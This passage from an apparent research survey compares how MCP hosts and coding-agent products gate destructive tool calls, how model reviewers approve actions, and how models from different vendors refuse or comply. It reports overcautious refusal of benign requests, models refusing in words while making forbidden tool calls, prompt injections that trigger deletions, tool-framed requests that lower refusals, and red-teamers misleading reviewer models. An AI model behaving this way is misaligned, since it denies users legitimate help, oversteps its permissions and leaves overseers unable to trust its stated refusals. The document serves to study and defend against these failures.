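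On the server with only a destructive label, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. Most attempts on a T2 server also succeeded, because the models supplied the confirmation value themselves. The experiment did not include the strongest current models, so the 479 deletions can't be used to predict how those models would behave. They do show that, in these SDKs, nothing outside the model prevented the deletion once an injection had succeeded.

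### Other comparisons of hosts

Two surveys found approval steps in about a third of applications, but they counted them differently. Majeed and colleagues counted any public host application whose code contained a blocking approval step, and found one in 37.2%. Yao and colleagues counted only applications with a rule-based approval step on the default path, which were 8 of 25, or 32%. The first study cites the chat program 5ire as requiring approval, while the second lists it as having no approval by default, though the program may also have changed between the two readings. Either way, 37.2% is probably a high estimate of the share of these applications that ask new users for approval under default settings.

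Other controls are more common than approval steps. In the survey, 77.2% of applications let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and 90.8% keep a log. The most common arrangement, found in 40.0% of applications, has a log and on/off controls but no approval step. In these applications, the user can keep the deletion tool switched off, but once it is on, the model can run it without approval. Another 20.0% have neither on/off controls nor an approval step. The survey also covers software that few ordinary users would encounter. Tools for building or testing AI systems make up 21.6% of the applications, and components that manage servers make up 9.7%.

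In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the behavior of seven hosts rather than their code. In November 2025 they connected the hosts to a malicious server and recorded whether four kinds of attack succeeded. They rated 16 of the 28 host-attack combinations safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor was unsafe in all four tests. Cline was safe in three and unsafe in the fourth. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI were each safe in three tests and partly safe in the other. Langflow was safe in one and partly safe in three.

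These ratings cover more than confirmation. Some of the safe results came from a model refusing, and two came from terminal programs that cannot display a clickable link. Most of the hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI, Langflow and Cursor did not, so differences between models could account for some of the spread in ratings.

The study is most useful for its evidence on the quality of confirmations. In one test, Cursor let a tool read sensitive files after the user approved the action, but didn't warn the user of the risk. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every parameter of the call in the approval dialog, but the user had to scroll sideways to read the long ones. Yao and colleagues would count all of these calls as approved, so a host can do well in their matrix even if it leaves its user poorly informed.

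Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. Cline had an approval dialog in November 2025, but a year later Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default path. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, a companion paper by three of the same researchers (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), excludes OpenAI's Codex because it was not available when they began.

### How four products treat `readOnlyHint`

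Setting `readOnlyHint` to true on a search tool has a different outcome in each of four major products, according to their documentation and users, so a developer can't assume the tool will run without a prompt in every host.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* says that ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint`, treats tools without it as write actions, and requires confirmation for write actions by default. But in the forum thread *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, some developers report a "write" badge and a prompt on every call despite a correct label. A reply written on OpenAI's behalf in another thread, *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, says a read-only label "isn't an automatic exemption" because a model weighs the whole conversation before deciding whether to ask. The reply points out that even a read can leak data, since the search terms go to the server. Developer mode and ordinary ChatGPT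 apps may follow different rules here, or OpenAI may have changed them over time.

Codex, from the same company, uses a fixed rule. According to Yao and colleagues, Codex CLI skips the prompt if a tool is labeled either read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. It therefore asks before a correctly labeled email tool sends anything, because that tool is open-world. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that the destructive label takes precedence if a server labels a tool both read-only and destructive. OpenAI's developers introduced this precedence in February 2026 (colby-oai, 2026, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*). Users can route eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of a person.

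VS Code currently has two systems for running agents, and they handle confirmations differently. In the older built-in system, `readOnlyHint` affects whether the user sees a confirmation before the call, which matches what Yao and colleagues found in the code. Microsoft will remove that system in February 2027. For its replacement, which VS Code shares with other Copilot products, Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* tells server authors not to assume that the hint bypasses approval, because "tool annotations describe behavior, not permission grants." Whether the user sees a confirmation depends on the session's permissions, the organization's policy and earlier approvals. A tool that ran without confirmation in VS Code last year may therefore require it after the change, even if its label and server stay the same.

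Claude Code appears to use the hint to schedule tool calls rather than to decide when to ask for confirmation. MCPBlog (2026) reports that Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel, at roughly double the usual rate, and runs other tools one at a time so that their changes don't conflict. Anthropic describes permission rules that users and administrators write, which match tools by name. For example, a rule can allow every tool on a GitHub server whose name begins with `get_`. Claude Code checks rules that deny or ask before rules that allow. Permission modes also affect the result. On several paid plans, sessions start in a mode where a classifier decides most prompts in place of the user, according to Anthropic's reference page on tools.

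Anthropic also supports its own mark, `requiresUserInteraction`. Claude Code prompts the user before running a tool with this mark, even when the user's script has approved the call. Many server authors want this behavior from a destructive label, but the mark is not one of the four shared hints, so they cannot count on it in another vendor's host.

Yao and colleagues found that a destructive label did not change how 39 of their 41 hosts handled an ordinary call. Some of those hosts would have prompted anyway, and the others ignored the label. Official accounts can make hosts seem more alike. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's blog called confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations, which may be true of the hosts that use them. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, describes a cycle in which server authors omit labels because most hosts ignore them, and host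 developers build little on labels because most servers omit them. Codex CLI also runs tools labeled read-only in parallel, and Vaughan expects the gain in speed to encourage labeling. That incentive would apply to wrong labels too, and in Codex CLI a wrong `readOnlyHint` can also mean that the user isn't asked to confirm a call.

### What each remedy would cost

Yao and colleagues recalculated their results under three changes. The table gives the percentages for the 25 open-source applications. "Harmless tools" are tools that the program flagged as possibly destructive but the coders cleared.

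| Default behavior | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User is asked about harmless tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7 | 0.7 | 32.5 |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Every host prompts unless a tool is labeled safe | 5.4 | 0.7 | 82.6 |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0 | 71.0 | 32.5 |

If every host supported elicitation, little would change, because a host can only relay questions that servers send, and most servers never send any. It would help the user of the database server in Cline, but almost no one else.

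The largest practical gain comes from following the specification's defaults and prompting for every tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled as safe. Some of those labels are probably errors, while others, such as those on messaging tools, may fit the official definition. Letting only read-only tools skip the prompt would catch both, but users would see even more prompts. OpenAI added an optional mode of this kind to Codex CLI in July 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *The Writes Mode*). The true remainder is at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts when the tools that the flagging program missed are included.

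The rule would also interrupt users more often, with confirmation prompts for 82.6% of the harmless tools instead of 32.5%. These are borderline tools that make reversible changes, so the figure does not apply to every search or lookup. But lookups that servers leave unlabeled would also trigger prompts. Better labeling by servers would reduce these interruptions without weakening the rule.

Confirmation prompts can fail because people stop reading them. Milani Fard and the two Huangs describe Cursor users who grow tired of approving commands and accept them in batches, so they can approve a malicious one without noticing. Yao and colleagues counted whether a person had to decide but did not measure whether the person read the prompt. If users approve four prompts in five without looking, part of the improvement from 60.7% to 5.4% does not reflect real review. Nobody has yet measured how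 large that part is for MCP hosts.

If every destructive tool failed closed, no destructive call would run without approval, but the tools would lose most of their usefulness because 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the tool would refuse a call that the user had already approved in the host, as in Gemini CLI above.

To avoid that waste, Yao and colleagues suggest adding an item to the list of capabilities a host sends to a server, declaring that the host obtains a person's approval. The database server could then proceed in Gemini CLI, request confirmation itself in Goose, and refuse in Cline. The server could not verify the declaration, just as it cannot now verify that a person answered an elicitation. Vendors would also have to agree on when a host may declare this. Qwen Code's classifier, Claude Code's automatic mode and Codex's reviewer agent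 all use a model where the specification recommends a human. A host that counted such a review as approval would send the server the same signal as one that had asked the user.

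## Are vendors' permission settings becoming alike, and is the protocol the cause?

Several vendors now let a second AI model decide, in place of the user, whether an agent may take a risky action. Anthropic added such a mode to Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026. OpenAI's Codex had one by April, and Microsoft and GitHub made theirs generally available in October. The permission menus in these products now look much alike, but new users still start in different modes. The settings are most alike for actions that don't pass through MCP, so the protocol is an unlikely cause.

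### The permission modes of four products

Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three permission levels for VS Code: Manual permissions, Assisted permissions and Allow all. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, lists three for Codex: Ask for approval, Approve for me and Full access. In both products, the middle setting has a model review the actions that would otherwise prompt the user, and the last setting removes the prompts.

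OpenAI arrived at this short list partly by removing options. In August 2026 it dropped the `--full-auto` shortcut and retired the `untrusted` policy, as Vaughan reported in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). Under `untrusted`, Codex ran only known-safe read operations without asking, so users lost one of the more cautious settings.

Claude Code has six modes. Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode lets the agent edit files freely, one restricts it to planning, one refuses any action that would need a prompt, and one skips nearly all checks. In auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews actions. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI has four modes, and most tools that write need confirmation in the default mode.

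The table describes each product in its default mode for new users. "By" gives the month of a document that describes the feature, so the feature itself may be older.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Auto (from August 2026) | Ask for approval | Default | Manual |
| Runs without a prompt | Reads, edits in the working folder, and whatever the classifier approves | Reads, edits and commands inside the sandbox | Mostly tools that only read | Whatever the user's settings approve |
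| Prompts the user | Actions under an "ask" rule, and some marked MCP tools | Leaving the workspace, using the network, destructive MCP tools | Most tools that write | Everything else |
| Sandbox | Optional, for shell commands | On, with network off (by October 2025) | Optional | Optional, with network on |
| Model can approve | Yes (March 2026) | Yes, if the user turns it on (April 2026) | No such mode (August 2026) | Yes, if the user selects it (October 2026) |
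| "Always allow" | Saved rules for tools and commands (by June 2026) | Saved rules for how a command begins | Rules in policy files (by February 2026) | Exact command, prefix or all commands, for a session, a project or always |

Suppose a user tells each product to "delete the old draft", and the document store's server has correctly labeled its deletion tool as destructive. Codex, Gemini CLI and VS Code would all ask the user for approval, unless an earlier approval covers the tool. Claude Code's auto mode would pass the call to a classifier, which would probably approve it because the user named the thing to delete. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on August 14, 2026, and by November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The four products therefore handled this request more similarly in July than they do now, even though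 the choices they offer have become more similar.

Vendors also use the word "sandbox" for different protections. The Codex sandbox blocks network access unless the user allows it, a default already described in an October 2025 copy of documentation by OpenAI (2025). The Copilot sandbox in VS Code permits outbound connections by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. With these defaults, the Codex sandbox would block a command that tries to send a stolen password to an outside address, but the Copilot sandbox would not.

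Neither sandbox does much about an MCP server that runs elsewhere. If the document store is on the internet, the deletion happens on a remote computer, where the host's sandbox has no effect, so approval matters more for such a tool than for a shell command. Codex can confine a server that runs on the user's own machine, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example. VS Code can do so too if the user configures it.

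"Always allow" also has different consequences in different products. A user of any of these products can save a rule that approves every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost any code. In Codex, a rule like this lets the command run outside the sandbox. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the rule and sends the command to the classifier, then restores the rule when the user leaves that mode.

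### How a model reviews an action

Claude Code applies the user's saved rules first, with a few exceptions. It then allows read-only actions and edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the tools' results, so instructions planted in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate check scans those results for suspicious content.

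Since the classifier reads the user's messages, the user can grant or restrict permissions in ordinary sentences. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to push code to a shared repository. Permission for a dangerous action has to be more specific. To allow a forced overwrite of a shared branch, the user has to name the branch, because "you can force-push" is too vague. Claude Code may also drop the message containing these instructions when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a saved deny rule for anyone who needs a guaranteed block.

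Codex's review system, Auto-review, has far fewer actions to check because the sandbox already limits most actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), written by the system's developers, gives an illustration of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer examines the other 720 and approves 713. After the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer route four times and stops to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

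The 720 can include MCP calls, so if the user has turned on Auto-review, a reviewer model can give the approval that Codex requires for a tool labeled destructive. In April 2026, the agent's requests for additional permissions always went to the user, according to *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (Vaughan, 2026). By June, OpenAI listed them among the requests the reviewer handles.

The products differ most in what happens when the model doesn't approve an action. In VS Code with Assisted permissions selected, the user sees the action and decides whether to allow it. Claude Code and Codex instead return the refusal to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. A Claude Code user may see only a notice that something was blocked, though Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

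Claude Code and Codex both fail closed, meaning they refuse the action when the reviewer doesn't reach a verdict. MCP has no rule for this case.

A test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests how much protection can vary between similar modes. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, gave Claude Code and Codex the same browser tools over MCP and ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full access.

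Auto-review evidently helped, since the attack success rate in Codex fell by more than two-thirds. But most of the gap between the vendors probably comes from the models, because the Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with permission checks off. Anthropic, which sponsored and published the comparison, also has an interest in the outcome, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, though, so any bias from this should have made the test harder for Claude.

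In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic data, the reviewer caught 99.3% of a set of prompt injections and 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent exceeded its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They also don't expect the reviewer to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model can make its requests look harmless.

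### Do users read the prompts?

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify these modes by arguing that ordinary permission prompts fail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August announcement puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, because most of the actions were probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when the question is about the work itself.

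Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six that auto mode let through.

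The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with prompts wearing people down, but fatigue doesn't fully explain the misses, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have arrived with a habit of clicking through, and others may not have recognized the danger. Developers protecting their own files might do better, since mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for the testers. The experiment used commands, so it doesn't establish how carefully people read prompts for MCP tools.

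Evidence from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work.

CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding-agent users that doesn't depend on either vendor's data. Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Many of these developers seem to check the finished code more closely than the actions they approve.

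Users of rival products also bypass permission prompts in the same ways. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and many users had saved rules that allow any Python command. OpenAI found the same Python rules among a "sizable minority" of its internal users. One person had saved a rule that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

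The timing suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same solution separately. Anthropic announced auto mode in late March 2026, and users of OpenAI's Codex were already configuring a reviewer by April 20. OpenAI had evaluated the reviewer on a sample of its own agents' work from March. It probably began before it saw Anthropic's announcement, because a month is little time to copy, test and release such a system. GitHub's version became generally available seven months after Anthropic's, so GitHub had ample time to learn from both companies.

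User fatigue explains why vendors wanted fewer prompts, but not why so many replaced them with a model reviewer. A vendor could instead rely on a stricter sandbox or ask only about the most serious actions. Google's documentation for Gemini CLI still listed no model reviewer in August 2026, though Gemini CLI users presumably tire of prompts too. The vendors that chose a model reviewer also had models cheap and accurate enough for the job, which would have been much less true when these products first appeared.

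Vendors also face similar pressure from large customers. GitHub (2026) lets a company's administrators forbid "Allow all" while keeping "Assisted permissions". Anthropic lets them turn off auto mode, and OpenAI lets them limit who or what may review a request. A company that buys tools from several vendors has good reason to demand the same controls from each.

### What vendors have copied from one another

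Vendors share some details that are too arbitrary to result from solving the same problem. In Claude Code, the user presses Shift+Tab to move between permission modes, though nothing about permissions requires that shortcut. The same keys work in Gemini CLI, as Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* mentions, and in the coding agent from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents.

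The name "YOLO" (you only live once) has spread in the same way. Gemini CLI and LangChain's agent both use it for the mode without approvals, and `--yolo` is a short form of the equivalent setting in Codex. Copying best explains such details, but it is a less convincing explanation for the rules themselves. Products from Docker and Kilo sort actions into allow, ask and deny, and the code editor Zed uses allow, confirm and deny, but almost anyone designing a permission system would arrive at those outcomes.

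When developers fork a product, they start a new one from a copy of its code and inherit its settings. *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, describes an agent that has a mode named Bypass Approvals and gives special protection to the configuration files that VS Code keeps in a project. Snowflake therefore probably built on VS Code's code or followed its design closely.

Qwen Code, a fork of Gemini CLI by the Chinese company Alibaba, provides a better test because its origin is certain. In April 2026, a copy of its documentation hosted by Mintlify listed four modes: plan, default, auto-edit and YOLO. These match Gemini CLI's four modes, and the default mode required approval before editing files or running shell commands. By the time Yao and colleagues read the code later that year, a fresh installation started in a mode called AUTO, which uses a classifier.

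The fork explains the four inherited modes but not the fifth, AUTO, which Gemini CLI didn't have. MCP doesn't explain it either, because both products use the protocol and its recommendation about human confirmation hadn't changed, yet only Alibaba's fork replaced the prompt. Alibaba's developers may have faced the same complaints about prompts as other vendors, or they may have followed Claude Code, whose auto mode came out shortly before. The name AUTO is only weak evidence that they followed Claude Code, since it is also an obvious name.

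Other researchers at Alibaba have studied Anthropic's policy. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents by Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University, takes its risk categories partly from the published rules for Claude Code's auto mode. This doesn't establish that Qwen Code uses the same rules. But it does mean that other vendors' agents can be tested partly against Anthropic's list of dangerous actions, and developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure.

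### What the protocol and the directories explain

Vendors' permission settings are more alike for built-in tools than for MCP tools, which suggests that MCP is not the cause of the likeness. The mode names, saved command rules and model reviewers that vendors have in common apply largely to shell commands, file edits and network access, which are usually built into the host. For MCP tools, some vendors base permission decisions on annotations, while others ignore them.

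The protocol also recommends confirmation prompts, yet vendors have been moving toward showing fewer of them. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog reported that no host displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so these shared labels weren't shaping what the prompts contained.

MCP could have contributed indirectly. It makes tools easy to connect, which gives an agent more actions that need the user's approval and could tire users faster. But vendors' examples of this fatigue are mostly shell commands and simple network requests, which would have produced prompts without MCP. The effect is probably small for coding agents, though it could be larger in a chat application that gets most of its tools from outside servers.

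The protocol's influence is easiest to see in how some hosts treat destructive tools. Like Codex, Salesforce's coding agent singles them out. According to Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, one setting automatically approves MCP calls that write data but still asks before destructive ones, such as deleting or deploying. But Salesforce may not rely on the server's label to decide which tools are destructive.

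Tool directories could turn the protocol's recommendations into requirements for listing. MCP makes annotations optional, but a vendor can refuse to list a server without them in its directory, and OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for them. A developer who adds annotations to get into one directory will send them to every other host too, so one vendor's rule can give its rivals better information.

These directory rules bind server developers, not hosts. A directory can reject a deletion tool that claims to be read-only, but it doesn't control whether VS Code asks before running a correctly labeled one. The rules therefore can't explain why permission modes are similar. They could reduce differences in future, but only among the few hosts that act on labels.

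The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, comes closer to standardizing the confirmation itself. An agent that needs approval sends the editor a permission request that describes the action and lists choices, such as allowing it once or always. The editor shows the choices and returns the user's selection. Agents from two vendors can therefore produce nearly identical dialogs in the same editor.

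That protocol still leaves the main decisions to the agent and the editor. The agent decides which actions need a request and how widely "always" applies, and the editor may answer for the user if the settings permit it. One vendor's agent might send a request before deleting the draft, while another's might run its own classifier and send none. The user would see the same dialog from both agents, but in different situations.

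### What evidence of a cause would look like

None of the studies described so far compares vendors before and after they adopted a shared protocol. Yao and colleagues recorded only one version of each host. The dated documentation of the four products does record changes, but those changes came more than a year after the products began to support MCP, and several vendors made them within months of one another. There is currently no direct evidence that MCP caused the convergence or that it had no effect.

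A simple before-and-after comparison would also be hard. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all came out after MCP's release in November 2024, so they have no pre-MCP period to examine. Some open-source hosts are older, and a researcher could use their public code histories to trace how each version treats a deletion tool by default. But those hosts changed in many other ways as the models improved, so it would be difficult to isolate the protocol's effect.

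A future change to the protocol would allow a cleaner test. Suppose the maintainers began to require confirmation, which the protocol now only recommends, for tools labeled destructive. A researcher could then track how the same hosts handle deleting a document through an MCP server, which the requirement would cover, and deleting a file with a built-in command, which it would not. If hosts began to agree on the MCP deletion but still differed on the built-in one, the protocol would be the likely cause. If they became more alike on both, tired users, demanding customers or imitation would be better explanations.

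## Do models from different vendors behave alike when given the same tools?

Researchers can compare vendors at a single moment without waiting for the protocol to change. They send each vendor's model the same request, connect it to the same tools, and count how often it refuses, complies or does something it shouldn't. They usually run the models in a simple agent program of their own, which leaves out the confirmation prompts and permission modes of products such as Claude Code and Codex. The results therefore reflect the model and any filters its vendor runs around it.

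### Refusals in plain text

Models differ widely even without tools. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design prompts in May 2026. The prompts came in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task is the same, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and only the target differs. The target is a harmless human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism in the dual-use version.

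Each model answered every prompt five times, with the same one-line system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Other models then judged the answers, but none judged answers from its own vendor's models. A strict refusal is an answer that declines the task or deflects to a different one. The table gives the share of strict refusals for nine of the models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
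|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
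| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, including more than nine in ten of the benign requests, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean good judgment. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtract each model's benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. The result, called Youden's J, is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. Grok 4.20 has the highest score, 0.787, and Kimi K2.6 has 0.038.

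This score counts every dual-use refusal as correct, which is debatable because those prompts still describe legitimate research. On 15 extra prompts with a plainly harmful aim, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96.0% of the time, although it refused only 17.0% of the dual-use prompts. Google may simply have chosen a different threshold for refusal.

Models with similar overall refusal rates can refuse different kinds of requests. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write analysis scripts and 57% of requests to predict a protein's structure. Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than half of the scripting requests but at least 70% of requests for most kinds of design work. A researcher who switched between them would lose help with different parts of the same project.

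The vendor strongly predicted refusal, mainly because of Anthropic. After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for all the others. The 95% interval, allowing for the small number of models, runs from about 6 to 78. Among the remaining vendors, knowing which one made a model helped little in predicting refusal. The refusal rates of OpenAI's two models, for instance, differ by 45 percentage points in the table.

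The researchers attribute the Anthropic effect to the "access path", meaning everything between a request and its answer, including any filter the vendor runs before or after the model. Of Anthropic's 2,223 strict refusals, 2,218 received the same reason code, for safety policy, which suggests a few standard refusal messages rather than case-by-case decisions by the model. On the plainly harmful prompts, all of Anthropic's refusals came back as filtered content. When the researchers tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of questions, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those of models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce this pattern.

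The study can't establish how much the Claude models would refuse without the filter, because it accessed them only through Anthropic's own service. For an agent, the filter adds one more point at which a task can stop, before the model has chosen a tool. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six frontier models refused every protein-design task in an agent with specialized tools, even though the tools worked.

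### Refusing in words while making the call

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Mind the GAP* (February 2026), Cartagena and Teixeira measured the two behaviors separately. They tested one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which makes GLM-4.7. The tests covered six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, the model had four or five mock tools that returned records with planted personal details.

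Seven scenarios per field involved requests for data that the model should not have accessed, and five of the seven used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Two more scenarios involved legitimate requests. The researchers ran every scenario with three system prompts, two wordings and three levels of monitoring, and repeated each combination three times. After removing errors, they had 17,420 data points.

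They call a run "TC-safe" if the model attempts no forbidden tool call. They call it "T-safe" if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the planted personal details. Their main measure of divergence, GAP, counts the runs in which the text is safe and the tool calls are not:

GAP = T-safe and not TC-safe

In one pharmaceutical scenario, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried restricted clinical data and exported a document. A model that never refuses in words has a GAP of zero, so a low GAP rate alone is not reassuring. The measure also uses only the final message, so it includes runs in which a model retrieved the data and then declined to share it. A late refusal like this still keeps the data from the user, but it would not prevent the harm if the tool had deleted records instead of reading them.

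The neutral system prompt contained no safety advice. A second version told the model to check that each action was authorized, and a third urged it to use its tools freely. The table gives the share of TC-safe runs in the seven forbidden scenarios, and the GAP rate with the neutral prompt.

| Model | Neutral | Safety advice | Tools encouraged | Range in points | GAP, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
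| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 | 7% |

The safety advice raised every model's safe rate, but GPT-5.2's rose by 42 points and Claude's by only 15. Encouraging tool use lowered the safe rate of five models and raised DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek made about half as many calls in response. Developers therefore can't expect one system prompt to have the same effect on different vendors' models.

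Text refusals also differed in how well they matched the models' actions. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%), which someone monitoring only the conversation would have missed. Claude had attempted a forbidden call in 7.2% of the runs where it refused in words.

Claude's lead shrinks when runs without tool calls are excluded. These runs automatically count as safe, and with the neutral prompt they made up 74% of Claude's runs, compared with 7% of DeepSeek's. Among the remaining runs, all six models had safe rates between 11% and 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is not much better than the other models at telling permitted calls from forbidden ones.

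That conclusion may be too harsh, because the narrower comparison leaves out successes in which a model recognizes a forbidden request at once and calls no tools. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 runs with legitimate requests, but this could reflect either good judgment or a general reluctance to use tools. Evidence on how often each model completed the legitimate tasks would help separate the two.

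In 222 of its 254 unsafe runs, Claude identified the risk and went ahead anyway, according to an automated keyword search that gives only a rough count. In one of them, Claude recognized a manipulation attempt and resolved not to help bypass security, but then requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools, which somebody else had written, had their own access controls. Server developers and host vendors make the same assumption when each leaves confirmation to the other. Software rules blocked Claude's requests in that run, but the researchers also ran the models without such rules.

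*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, tests the effect of tools more directly. It uses 1,040 pairs of prompts in which one prompt states a harmful aim plainly and the other expresses the same aim as a series of tool operations. With the tool version, refusal rates fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

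Tools made these three models less alike. They were about 8 points apart when the request was plain and about 25 points apart when it came as tool operations. This is probably because vendors have long trained their models to recognize harmful requests in ordinary sentences, but have trained them less evenly to recognize harm spread over several innocent-looking steps. The type of harm also mattered, since the models often complied with tool-framed requests involving fraud or discrimination but still mostly refused to produce hate speech, where the harm lies in the text itself.

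### Planted instructions on identical MCP servers

In those tests, the harmful request came from the user. MCP also exposes models to servers that the user trusts but shouldn't, and to content where an attacker has planted instructions. Three benchmarks compare models on identical MCP servers under such attacks. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

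Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested ten models with 405 tools and 2,000 attack instances. The highest attack success rate was 75.83%. Stronger models were more vulnerable, which they attribute to the models' skill at calling tools and following instructions. Models that follow instructions well can also follow planted ones, and many attacks work only if the model can carry out the steps correctly. A weak model may "resist" an attack because it fails to make the tool call.

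Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, found a similar trade-off among leading open and proprietary models. Models that were better at completing tasks tended to be worse at defending against attacks, and none was strong at both. The researchers adapted 245 tasks on real MCP servers, including financial analysis, web search and managing code repositories, and added one attack to each. They recorded separately whether the task and the attack succeeded. In one example, the user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson and the agent looks up Tesla instead. The trade-off appeared even though nearly half of the attacks aimed to make the task fail, so blocking them should have improved a model's chance of finishing the task.

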